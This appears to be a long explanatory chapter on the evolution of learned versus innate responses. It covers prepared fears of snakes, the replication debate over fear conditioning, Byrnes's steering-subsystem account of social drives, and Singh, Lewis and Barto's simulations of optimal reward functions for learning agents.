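A learner that makes a mistake once in ten encounters has a q of 0.9. If the berry is safe in 95% of generations, the fixed response is right 95% of the time and does better than the learner. If the berry is safe in only 60% of generations, the fixed response is right only 60% of the time and does much worse. The two do equally well at 90%. Learning also takes time and energy. If that harms the learner as much as being wrong in another 5% of encounters, the fixed response does better whenever it suits more than 85% of generations.

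Averages can mislead here because a fixed response is wrong for all its carriers at once. Suppose each animal has one parent, inherits its behaviour, and leaves an average of 1.1 young if it is always right and 0.1 if it is always wrong, with values in between in proportion. A fixed response that suits 95% of generations averages 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.05 young per animal, and a learner that is right 90% of the time averages 1.0. But a lineage's size is multiplied each generation. Over twenty generations, one of them bad, the fixed line shrinks by more than a third, to 1.1¹⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.61 of its original size, while the learners' line stays the same size. When a bad generation is nearly fatal, selection can favour learning even though the fixed response is right more often.

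An error rate also doesn't measure how harmful each error is. A monkey that had to be bitten before it learned to fear snakes might die from the bite, so it matters that monkeys can learn the fear by watching others.

Dunlap-Lehtilä tested the basic comparison in a separate experiment over 30 generations of flies. She varied how reliable experience was and how constant the best action stayed, and found that the two together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. This is better evidence than a calculation, but *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* describes the literature that tests these ideas directly as still small. It also points out that the meaning of "change" differs considerably between models.

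In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals gave up foraging time to learn. Learning persisted under a broad range of conditions because better choices later made up for the lost time. But animals that started with random neural networks gained nothing from learning, so the time they spent on it could shrink to zero before the networks had improved enough to use it. The researchers avoided this by fixing the learning period at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations. The simulation is therefore good evidence that selection can maintain learning, but weaker evidence about how learning begins to evolve.

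### Islands without predators

Wariness also takes time away from feeding, and where there are no predators, an animal that runs from every large shape gains nothing in return. Many island animals are strikingly tame. When Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos in 1835, he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun.

Rödl, Berger and colleagues measured this tameness in Galápagos marine iguanas in 2007. The iguanas had lived almost free of predators for between 5 and 15 million years, until feral cats and dogs reached some of the populations about 150 years ago. The researchers chased iguanas and measured corticosterone, a hormone that normally rises under stress. It did not rise in animals that had never been chased before. With experience, the hormonal response came back quickly and the iguanas began to flee from further away, but they would have needed to flee from about ten times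 further still to escape a cat or a dog.

So the iguanas could learn to be afraid, but not afraid enough. Inherited limits constrain how much an animal can learn, and a lineage that has not needed to flee for millions of years may have lost some of its capacity to learn fear, as well as the habit of fleeing.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a new danger. Cats were new to the iguanas, but the iguanas' remote mainland ancestors surely knew other predators. That ancestral experience didn't help the iguanas because selection had long since stopped maintaining the fear response. An inherited fear tends to last only while the danger kills often enough for the fear to do more good than harm.

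### Sockets, cars and snakes

No human ancestor met an electrical socket, and a socket gives no warning, such as a noise or smell, that human senses could have evolved to notice. A small child is likely to find it interesting, so adults have to cover the socket or teach the child to fear it. Inherited responses cover part of the danger from cars, because people flinch when something large rushes at them. But flinching does not help with a car that is still some way off and approaching faster than any predator could, or with the risk of driving one. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet phobias of cars are far less familiar than phobias of spiders.

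Cook and Mineka similarly note that fears of snakes, spiders and heights are fairly common, while fears of hammers, guns, knives and electrical outlets are not, although people may be at least as likely to have bad experiences with the latter group. To explain this, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that people are biologically prepared to acquire fears of things that threatened their early ancestors, because those who acquired such fears quickly had an advantage.

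The pattern of phobias suggests an innate bias, but it has another possible explanation. People handle knives and sockets every day without harm, and long safe experience with an object generally makes it harder to learn to fear it. City dwellers have hardly any safe experience with snakes, and they have heard stories about them since childhood.

### The dispute over snake and spider pictures

Laboratory tests of the idea in people mostly follow a method that Öhman and his colleagues introduced in the 1970s. Participants look at pictures, some of which come with a mild electric shock. For some participants these show snakes or spiders, and for others they show neutral things such as flowers or mushrooms. The researchers measure the slight rise in skin conductance that comes with sweating. Then they stop the shocks and see how long the response takes to fade, a process called extinction. If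 people are prepared to fear snakes, the response to snakes should fade more slowly than the response to flowers.

In the early experiments it did. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) drew on such results and on the work with monkeys to argue that humans and other mammals have an evolved fear module centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. They proposed that this module responds more readily to dangers from the evolutionary past than to other things, works automatically, and is hard to influence by thinking.

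However, skin conductance is an imperfect measure of fear, as Cook and Mineka had already noted. The early response to a picture may reflect attention more than fear, and researchers cannot ethically give volunteers anything like a real phobia. Every adult participant has also come across snakes before, at least in stories, so these experiments, unlike those with laboratory-reared monkeys, cannot separate an inherited bias from a cultural one.

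Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2018 and concluded that the slower extinction of learned fear of snakes and spiders replicates poorly. Only 10 of 27 tests showed a significant effect. The reviewers suspected that journals had favoured positive results in the early years.

Del Giudice replied in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting successes and failures is not very informative when the studies are small. If each study has a 35% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), about two in three will miss it. By his corrected count, 11 of 26 tests were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

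Del Giudice also looked at how the significant p-values were distributed. If there were no real effect and no selective reporting, p-values below 0.05 would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect makes very small values more common, while adjusting an analysis until it reaches significance tends to produce values just under 0.05. Nine of the eleven values in his table are below 0.025, and his formal test also indicated that selective reporting could not explain all the positive results.

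Del Giudice roughly estimates that the difference between snakes or spiders and neutral pictures accounts for only about 3.5% of the relevant variation in the response, or 1.2% without the studies from Öhman's group. A study would need somewhere between 100 and 230 participants to have a good chance of detecting the smaller effect, and the typical study had 54. He concludes that the data tentatively support preparedness, but that it may be too weak to explain why people develop phobias.

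The dates in Del Giudice's table give some reason for further doubt. All eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981 were significant. Only three of the eighteen since then were, and Åhs and colleagues had counted one of those three as a failure. If typical studies had the power Del Giudice calculates for the smaller effect, between 27% and 54%, roughly five to ten of the eighteen should have been significant. Three could still occur by chance, and all three have p-values well below 0.05, so the later record doesn't rule out a small effect. But it suggests that much of the evidence comes from the early studies.

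Other experiments tested whether reasoning can weaken such fears. Researchers used shocks to condition people to fear either snakes and spiders or guns, then told them that no more shocks would come. Both fears weakened, with no difference between them. Guns are far too recent for selection to have prepared anyone to fear them, so the researchers took this as support for a cultural explanation. The result is evidence against the claim that reasoning cannot affect these fears. It is weaker evidence against an inherited readiness to learn them, since a person could learn a fear unusually fast and still lose it when told that the danger is over.

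Cook and Mineka's monkey experiments remain better evidence for a prepared fear of snakes than the human studies, although they had far fewer subjects. For humans, Del Giudice recommends one or more large studies with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance.

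## How an innate drive can attach to people and things evolution never met

An inherited readiness to fear snakes can rely on their recognisable shape, but shame has no such visual target. Adam Marblestone, who used to work in Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs a research organisation, used himself as an example in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast. After summarising some ideas of Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher, he imagined LeCun listening and complaining that he had got them wrong. The thought would make him ashamed and want to hide. Shame itself may well be innate, but none of Marblestone's ancestors had met LeCun or heard a podcast.

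Marblestone was responding to an earlier guest of Patel's, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that he found it mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires. A liking for the smell of food is easy to explain, because smells are chemicals and genes can build a connection from smell receptors to dopamine neurons. But people have no sense organ for good standing in society. Much of the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information, yet people reliably care about it. Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis for this.

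Sutskever had considered and rejected the idea that genes might attach reward to activity at a certain location in the cortex. Neurons there mostly connect to their neighbours, so regions with particular jobs end up in roughly the same place in everyone. Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, and he would be surprised if these people did not care about being liked. Some children lose half of their brain to surgery, and the usual regions all end up in the remaining half, which Sutskever thought was even stronger evidence against the idea.

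### Concepts without a fixed address

Turner (2022) had already turned this difficulty into a general argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees. The system will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can tell beforehand which of its circuits will hold the concept, so nobody can write a rule in advance that reads it. The same problem applies to genes and the brain. According to Turner, genes cannot specify a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death. The same is true of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or somebody's higher status. Turner accepts that genes influence all these thoughts, since they help to shape the whole brain, but he denies that they can wire a response directly to the concept.

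The argument assumes that people learn such concepts during their lives. Turner thinks the cortex probably learns from scratch, although he says his conclusion could hold even if it doesn't. *The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behaviour genetics to challenge the wider theory that Turner helped to develop. Turner has replied to such objections that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although selection can hardly have favoured it among early humans. Genes that affect how well parts of the brain learn could produce heritable differences without being linked to a particular concept, so heritability neither refutes nor supports Turner's assumption.

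The argument also assumes that a concept's location in the brain is not genetically predictable. It might be if every brain learned edges first, then shapes, then people, and stored each in a regular position relative to the last. Turner rejects this for much the same reason as Patel. The brain of a person blind from birth has a very different layout, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss the concept of a person, yet blind people still care about others.

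Most of the objections concern indirect ways for genes to find a concept. One commenter imagined a circuit that holds the equivalent of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, the circuit connects itself to whichever neuron responds to them most. Genes might similarly identify death as the thing that follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner replied that many of the concepts used to identify another would be just as inaccessible. Another commenter pointed out that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep.

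A different proposal, called proxy matching, requires the genes to specify much less. A simple innate circuit only has to respond to roughly the right things early in learning, and the learned concept then takes over. Turner doubted that this would locate concepts reliably. The commenter who proposed it agreed that it would work only in fairly normal surroundings, and argued that people's mistakes, such as getting angry at inanimate objects, fit this.

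Turner thinks genes can make use of the senses. The cells at the back of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces, and the detector to reward. Another commenter suggested that genes could also use signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and mating long before they had a large cortex, and genes could connect the newer learning machinery to those circuits. Turner agreed that evolution had not started from nothing, but did not see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify.

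Turner first put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at 4%, then raised it to about 8% after a conversation. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s critique that traced chicks' pecking to movements they make inside the egg, rather than to instinct. These figures are personal judgements, and they cover only direct access. One of Turner's allies wrote that they both accept that genes can guide learning through the senses, as in imprinting. So even if Turner is right that genes lack direct access, an inherited system could still train the brain to make the connection for itself.

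### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes such a system. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with more or less random connections and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that produce reflexes and rewards. In an essay for *Asterisk* magazine, Marblestone uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, although their learning subsystems are built in much the same way.

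The steering subsystem has its own crude senses, including the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that responds to simple patterns such as faces and sudden movement. If something small and dark skitters towards a child, she flinches. The detector makes mistakes, since a centipede can set it off and a venomous spider that sits still may not.

This detector alone would not make the child mind a spider she cannot see. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, points out that if her reward depended only on what the detector picked up, she could see a spider, close her eyes and feel better. She might stay wary for a while, but she would soon learn that unseen spiders cause no unpleasant feeling. Something has to extend the innate reaction itself to spiders she knows about but cannot see.

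Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor explains this. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch, giving more weight to the signals that help. The child's concept of a spider is active when one runs at her, so the predictor learns to use it. The concept is also active when somebody says there is a spider on her back. The predictor then responds, and its output can set off the innate reaction without any spider in view, so her genes did not need to contain anything about the word. These predictors are the narrow forecasts that Byrnes used to explain the salt-starved rats' behaviour.

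A toy version shows how this could work. Suppose that the predictor has two inputs, the sight of a spider and the concept of one, each of which is either 1 or 0. Its prediction is

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are their weights. After each event, the weight of every active input changes by α(y − p), where y is 1 if the child flinched and 0 if she did not. Let α be 0.2 and let both weights start at zero. When the first spider runs at her, both inputs are active and both weights rise to 0.2. After the second spider they are 0.32, and with more spiders they approach 0.5. If she then hears the word, only the concept is active, and the predictor gives about 0.5, or half a flinch.

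But people mention spiders far more often than spiders run at anyone. If each mention counted as a failed prediction, the weight of the concept would fall to 0.4, then 0.32, and the word would soon have no effect. Byrnes avoids this by proposing that the predictor learns only some of the time. In his example, it learns only while the person is paying attention to what she sees. When she imagines or remembers a spider, the predictor still responds, but its weights stay the same.

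Attention also helps the predictor learn about the right thing. Suppose a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. As he flinches, a reflex turns his eyes and thoughts to the spider, so he learns to react to spiders instead of to Taylor Swift.

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and laughter. Babies laugh when they meet mild signs of danger but are otherwise safe, as when someone tickles them. As they grow up, a predictor could connect laughter to more abstract situations that seem slightly dangerous but are safe, including jokes.

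Shame could work the same way if the steering subsystem had some crude signal of disapproval or status. The learned concept of an important scientist would help predict that signal and so become connected to shame. LeCun would then be a new example of a familiar kind of person, one whose good opinion matters. On the podcast, Marblestone said that people have innate heuristics for social status, but he did not explain what these heuristics detect, so a large part of Sutskever's question remains open.

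A computer model offers some support for the general approach. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), whose work Marblestone describes, started with a simple detector for one object making another move. The mover is often a hand, so the system can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the system can then use hands to learn where people are looking, without a built-in concept of gaze.

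### Chicks that follow a box

Filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns to follow its parent, is probably the simplest tested case of a crude preference guiding what an animal learns. If a newly hatched chick tends to approach something large that moves and stays nearby, it will usually approach its mother and can then learn what she looks like, so it does not need to inherit a picture of her. A chick that meets a person instead may follow the person.

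In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn published an experiment that separated the inherited and learned parts of chicks' preferences. They raised chicks in the dark, then showed some of them a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen. A control group saw only light. Two hours later, the chicks' preferences depended on which object they had seen. By 24 hours, preferences had shifted towards the fowl, even among chicks that had seen neither object.

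The inherited preference is not specific to hens. In later tests, chicks did not prefer the stuffed fowl to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, which eats chicks. The arrangement of a head and neck seemed to attract them. Horn's group also found that damage to a small region of the forebrain impaired what chicks learned about a particular object but not their general preference for the fowl.

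A chick can become attached to a red box, which none of its ancestors met, because its inherited preference only has to get learning started. This supports the idea that a crude innate preference guides the learning of a more detailed target. It doesn't test whether a learned predictor can extend an innate reaction to an abstract idea such as status, because a chick can see both a hen and a box.

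### Reactions to other people's feelings

Byrnes applies his account to sympathy and the wish to be liked. He suggests that faces, voices and ways of walking activate a signal in the steering subsystem that he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A learned predictor can also activate the signal when a person thinks of an absent friend.

It is harder to explain how innate circuits could respond to what someone else feels. Byrnes proposes that some predictors learn from a person's own feelings, so that her conscious feeling of stress comes to predict stress in her body. When she notices someone else, the conspecific signal turns her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is probably one she attributes to the other person, and the predictor responds to it as it would to her own.

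In Byrnes's example, you have a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor learns that conversations with Zoe are stressful for you. Another, trained on your own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. This would let the steering subsystem react to her feelings without having any concept of a boss.

Two further things determine how good or bad her feelings seem to you: whether she counts as a friend or an enemy, and how important the encounter feels. A rough formula for the resulting reward is

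R = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the brief jump in your arousal when you notice the person. If a friend is upset, with p = −1, f = 1 and a = 1, the reward is −1, which gives you a reason to help. If an enemy is equally upset, f is −1 and the reward is +1, which is schadenfreude. A friendly boss might have an a of 3, so her displeasure would feel three times as bad. The formula simplifies Byrnes's proposal, because he suspects that separate groups of neurons represent friend and enemy and that each group has different further effects.

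Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to value it when they are pleased with you in particular. *Social drives 1* calls this Approval Reward and distinguishes it from Sympathy Reward, which comes from a friend's happiness in general. Because the predictors respond to thoughts, approval can feel good long after the event, for instance when you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

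A drive that spreads through learned concepts can also spread to the wrong things. Byrnes gives concern for the suffering of teddy bears as an example, and thinks the engineer Blake Lemoine made a similar mistake when he tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. Sympathy can fail where it should apply, as with people who were indifferent to the suffering of slaves. It even gives people a reason to look away from a suffering friend, since that stops the unpleasant feeling, just as helping would.

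A reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's follow-up post, asked how this could explain why people punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already think it shows that the punisher values honesty, so somebody must have started punishing for another reason. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will choose only one. Beth makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from many such quarrels that people get angry about things they think are bad. Someone who wants to impress a person who values honesty can then get angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how the quarrel would turn Beth from friend to enemy.

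### How much of this has support

The evidence is strongest for the innate parts. In Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that the steering subsystem contains many specialised circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice meet again. Neither result shows how these circuits connect to learned concepts.

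Songbirds come closer to that. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it, though the brain suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's reward therefore depends on something it has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. However, comparing two sounds is much simpler than judging one's own reputation.

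Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his account. He calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind", but considers the specific social circuits much more speculative. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he wrote that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons for friend and enemy. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still only sketches an answer. Marblestone, who is enthusiastic about the theory, called it "very speculative" on the podcast and found it hard to say what the next experiment should be.

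### Culture and upbringing as a rival explanation

Perhaps most of what looks like an innate social desire is learned from other people. Culture can affect even simple perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A study from the 1960s found that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion did not affect San foragers of the Kalahari. This result concerns perception, not desire, but it is a reason not to assume that a response is innate because everyone nearby has it.

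Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that humans inherit general mental processes, which do many jobs in many species, rather than mechanisms specialised for rules. In her account, children develop specialised thinking about norms through social interaction. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval are central to this, acting as rewards and punishments that pass on a group's habits. A person could then feel ashamed before a famous scientist because years of praise and criticism had taught him whose opinion mattered.

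In a related argument from 2023, Beren Millidge proposed that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because it follows from the way brains learn what is rewarding. A learned model of reward that treats your own pain as bad may also treat the sight of another person's pain as bad, because the two are similar. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, just as a person can like feta and dislike tofu. He argues that without an innate reward to maintain it, empathy should fade as your brain learns that another person's injury does not hurt you.

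These accounts do not yet explain why approval is rewarding. It could be a learned reward. The people who smile at a baby also feed it and keep it warm, so the baby might learn to value smiles as the mouse learned to value the hedge. By Byrnes's reasoning, that learned value should fade once smiles stop bringing food and warmth. But one critic notes that kindness keeps bringing benefits almost everywhere. Someone who moves from a religious village to a city may find that being nice still impresses people, even though quoting the Bible no longer does. A learned desire for approval might therefore never fade.

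Sutskever's observation that nearly everyone cares about their standing can't settle whether this concern is innate, because nearly everyone also grew up depending on other people and could have learned it. A better test, like the experiments on curiosity in rats and monkeys, would look at whether approval still appeals to people after it has long brought them nothing else. If it did, that would be good evidence for an innate drive. The work on isolated mice suggests that a desire for company has an innate basis, but a mouse can want company without caring what other mice think of it.

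## A simulated reward for opening boxes that do not yet hold food

Computer simulations let researchers compare how well different innate drives serve a learner, which they cannot do by rerunning the evolution of shame or curiosity. They can decide what counts as fitness, what world the learners live in and which rewards compete. David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early example in 1991. Their simulated creatures inherited a network that scored how good a situation was, and during their lives they learned to act in ways that the network scored highly.

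In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed a general theory of what makes a reward good, which Ackley and Littman had lacked. Ackley and Littman had evolved secondary rewards, the kind that an animal usually learns. Singh and colleagues searched only for primary rewards and left the agents (the simulated learners) to learn the secondary ones. In 2010 they extended the work with Jonathan Sorg, in the paper that also collected the experiments on curious rats and monkeys.

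### Judging a reward by its results

An engineer who wants a program to collect food would normally reward it for collecting food. Singh and colleagues treat this as one candidate among many. They give the same agent each candidate reward in turn, let it live many lives in different environments, and measure how well each life went by a separate standard, its fitness. The optimal reward function is the candidate whose lives have the highest average fitness:

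r* = arg maxᵣ 𝔼[F(h)], where r ∈ R, E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here r is a candidate reward function, R is the set of candidates the agent could use, and A is the agent, including its learning rule. E is an environment, such as a particular arrangement of walls and food, and P gives the probability of each environment. The angle brackets stand for a lifetime in which the agent learns from r in that environment. The history h is everything the agent senses and does in that lifetime, and F converts h into a single number, the agent's fitness. 𝔼 is the average over possible environments and chance events within each lifetime. "arg max" selects the r that makes this average largest, and r* is that r.

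The optimal reward depends on P. Suppose that one reward leads the agent to ten meals in a meadow and none in a wood, while another leads it to six meals in either. If meadows and woods are equally common, the first reward averages five meals, so the second is optimal. If four in five environments are meadows, the first averages eight meals and is optimal.

R always includes a reward that copies fitness, so by definition the optimal reward can never do worse than that copy. The experiments could show whether some other reward does better, and what it would reward.

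### Two boxes and a hungry agent

The best-known experiment takes place on a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which gives six equally likely layouts. The layout stays the same throughout an agent's life. At each step the agent can try to move one square, open a box or eat.

A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes. The agent can therefore eat only on the step right after it opens the box. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step.

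The agent keeps a number, Q, for each action in each situation, as an estimate of the reward to come. After each step it updates the number by a rule called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

In this rule, s is the situation, a is the action, and r is now the reward the agent has just received. The new situation is s′, and the maximum is over all the actions b the agent could take there. α is the learning rate, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The rule is the same as the one for the salt lever's stored value, plus a term for what comes next. That term makes the squares on the way to a box valuable too if opening the box is rewarding. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and sometimes acts at random.

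Each candidate reward assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of seven combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The rewards did not depend on where the agent was, so they could favour opening boxes but not visiting a particular corner. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 candidates, trying several learning rates and amounts of random behaviour with each. They had picked the values to try after some experience with the task, so the search had human help from the start.

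The experiment had two versions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain fitness during that time.

### What the best reward paid for

These are the winning rewards, along with the best one that only distinguished eating from not eating:

| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only | Best copy of fitness, food in second half only |
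|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

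When food was available throughout, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box. When food came late, opening a box only reduced the penalty for hunger, from the usual 0.05 per step to 0.01 at a step when a box was half-open.

In the first half of its life, the agent can learn only from the smaller penalty it gets for opening a box, −0.01 instead of −0.05. If it never opens a box, it collects −0.05 × 10,000 = −500 over that half. If it opens one every ten steps, it collects −0.01 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 9,000 = −460. To do better, it has to find the boxes, learn the way through the gaps in the walls and keep opening them. Under the reward that copies fitness, every step of the first half is worth −0.01 whatever the agent does, so it gets no feedback from which to learn to open boxes.

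When food arrives, an agent with the best reward is already opening boxes and only has to eat. Its fitness rises at an almost constant rate from step 10,000. An agent whose reward copies fitness gains slowly at first, because it is still learning that opening a box leads to food, and then faster.

The small penalties for hunger also encourage exploration. The agent starts with every Q close to zero. When it tries an action and stays hungry, the Q for that action falls below zero, so the agent favours actions it has not tried. A reward that is positive for eating and zero otherwise cannot produce this effect, and it did much worse.

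The size of each reward also matters. Some candidate rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not take the time to eat. An experiment in the 2009 paper shows the same balance with food and water. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Among 3,240 candidates, every reward that did better than the best one based on fitness alone made thirst unpleasant to a hungry agent. The best candidate gave 0.04 less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. If a reward made relief from thirst too attractive, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

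The search therefore produced something like thirst, even though water added nothing to fitness directly. It also produced something like play in the agents that opened empty boxes. Singh and colleagues call the thirst-like reward extrinsic and the play-like reward intrinsic, but they regard the difference as one of degree. Sex, for example, is more directly connected with reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is reproductive success itself.

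### A disagreement about waiting

Agents given the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, while those given the reward that copied fitness mostly stayed by one box until it closed. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability to make running worthwhile. A box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average trip between boxes.

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) argue that waiting is better than running to the other box. Andrew Barto is thus an author on both sides of the question. They calculate a 68.4% probability that the agent's current box closes before the agent could reach the other one, but the distances they use give a lower figure. For boxes d steps apart, the probability is 1 − 0.9ᵈ, which is 41% at five steps and 79% at fifteen, and it averages about 57% over their list of layouts. Neither average shows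 that waiting brings more food, because the far box may also have closed while the agent was away. Running is probably better in some layouts and waiting in others.

Dabney and Barto also reran the task with another learning rule, in lives of 10,000 steps. Total fitness was 13,374 with the reward from the earlier search and 11,847 with a simple reward based on fitness, a modest gain of about 13%.

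A third reward scored slightly higher, at 13,833. The researchers had found it by repeatedly calculating which small changes to the reward would raise fitness. Agents with this reward learned quickly in some layouts and failed to learn in others. The formula for the optimal reward allows this because it depends only on average fitness. In nature, such a reward could be harmful for the same reason as a fixed taste for a berry that is occasionally poisonous, because one disastrous environment can shrink a whole lineage.

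### A bird that cannot see the worm

The second experiment in the 2010 paper gave the agent a handicap. The agent is a bird in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. The bird can see the worm only when it is on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

The bird counts what has followed each action in each situation, uses the counts as a model of the world, and plans the best course at every step. But in this model, each situation includes only what the bird senses now, not which corridors it has just checked. After a meal, the model predicts food where the bird has found it before, although the next worm is certain to be somewhere else.

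Singh and colleagues considered rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, and the two β's are weights. The second part is larger for actions the bird has not taken recently. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, the formula is a copy of fitness.

They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments, with lives of 10,000 steps. Birds whose reward was a copy of fitness ate 1.086 worms on average, because most of them got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate 60.51. Birds with the best reward, which had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, ate 408.70.

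These weights rewarded the birds more for variety than for food. An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.989 × ½ ≈ 0.49, and one last taken a hundred steps ago earns about 0.98. The difference is more than three times the 0.147 that a bird gets for eating. Even so, these birds ate nearly seven times as many worms as those that wandered at random, because they searched systematically.

In most applications of reinforcement learning, exploration is useful early on and wasteful later, but these birds had to keep exploring all their lives. The reward made up for a fault in how they learned. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as on the world, because a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would need a much weaker reward for novelty, or none.

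Singh and colleagues included the novelty term because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search only determined its weight. The experiment shows that selection could favour a lasting taste for novelty if mutations produced one, but not how such a taste first arose in animals.

### Why a copy of fitness can be a poor teacher

An agent would do very well with a simple copy of fitness as its reward if it lived long enough in an unchanging world and had a learning rule that could find the best behaviour. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, go further, arguing that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it valued only having as many descendants as possible than if it also valued eating and sex.

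The bird could have lived much longer and still failed, because its model of the world could not represent what it needed to know. None of the simulated agents was in that position. The agents in the boxes task usually died before they had learned the best behaviour, and fitness counted every meal they missed while learning. During half of each longer life, the copy of fitness gave them no useful feedback.

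A temporary bonus would not have solved these problems. Engineers often add shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Adding one has the same effect as starting the agent with different Q values, which experience gradually overwrites. In the boxes task, the bonus would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food. With a reward that copied fitness, the bird's best behaviour was itself the problem, so a bonus that didn't change which behaviour was best could not have helped for long.

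Curiosity in rats and monkeys seems to last, and engineers can build such a drive in more than one way. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe an early proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who rewarded a program for improving its predictions but not for making correct ones. A program rewarded for correct predictions could keep earning reward indefinitely by observing a blank wall.

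The advice in a standard textbook, which Barto co-wrote, is that designers should use reward to say what a robot should achieve, not how to achieve it. The reward for opening boxes breaks this rule and still works, but the researchers found it by testing tens of thousands of candidates against a separate measure of success. They still consider the rule good advice for people who write rewards by hand.

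### Robson's case for utility functions

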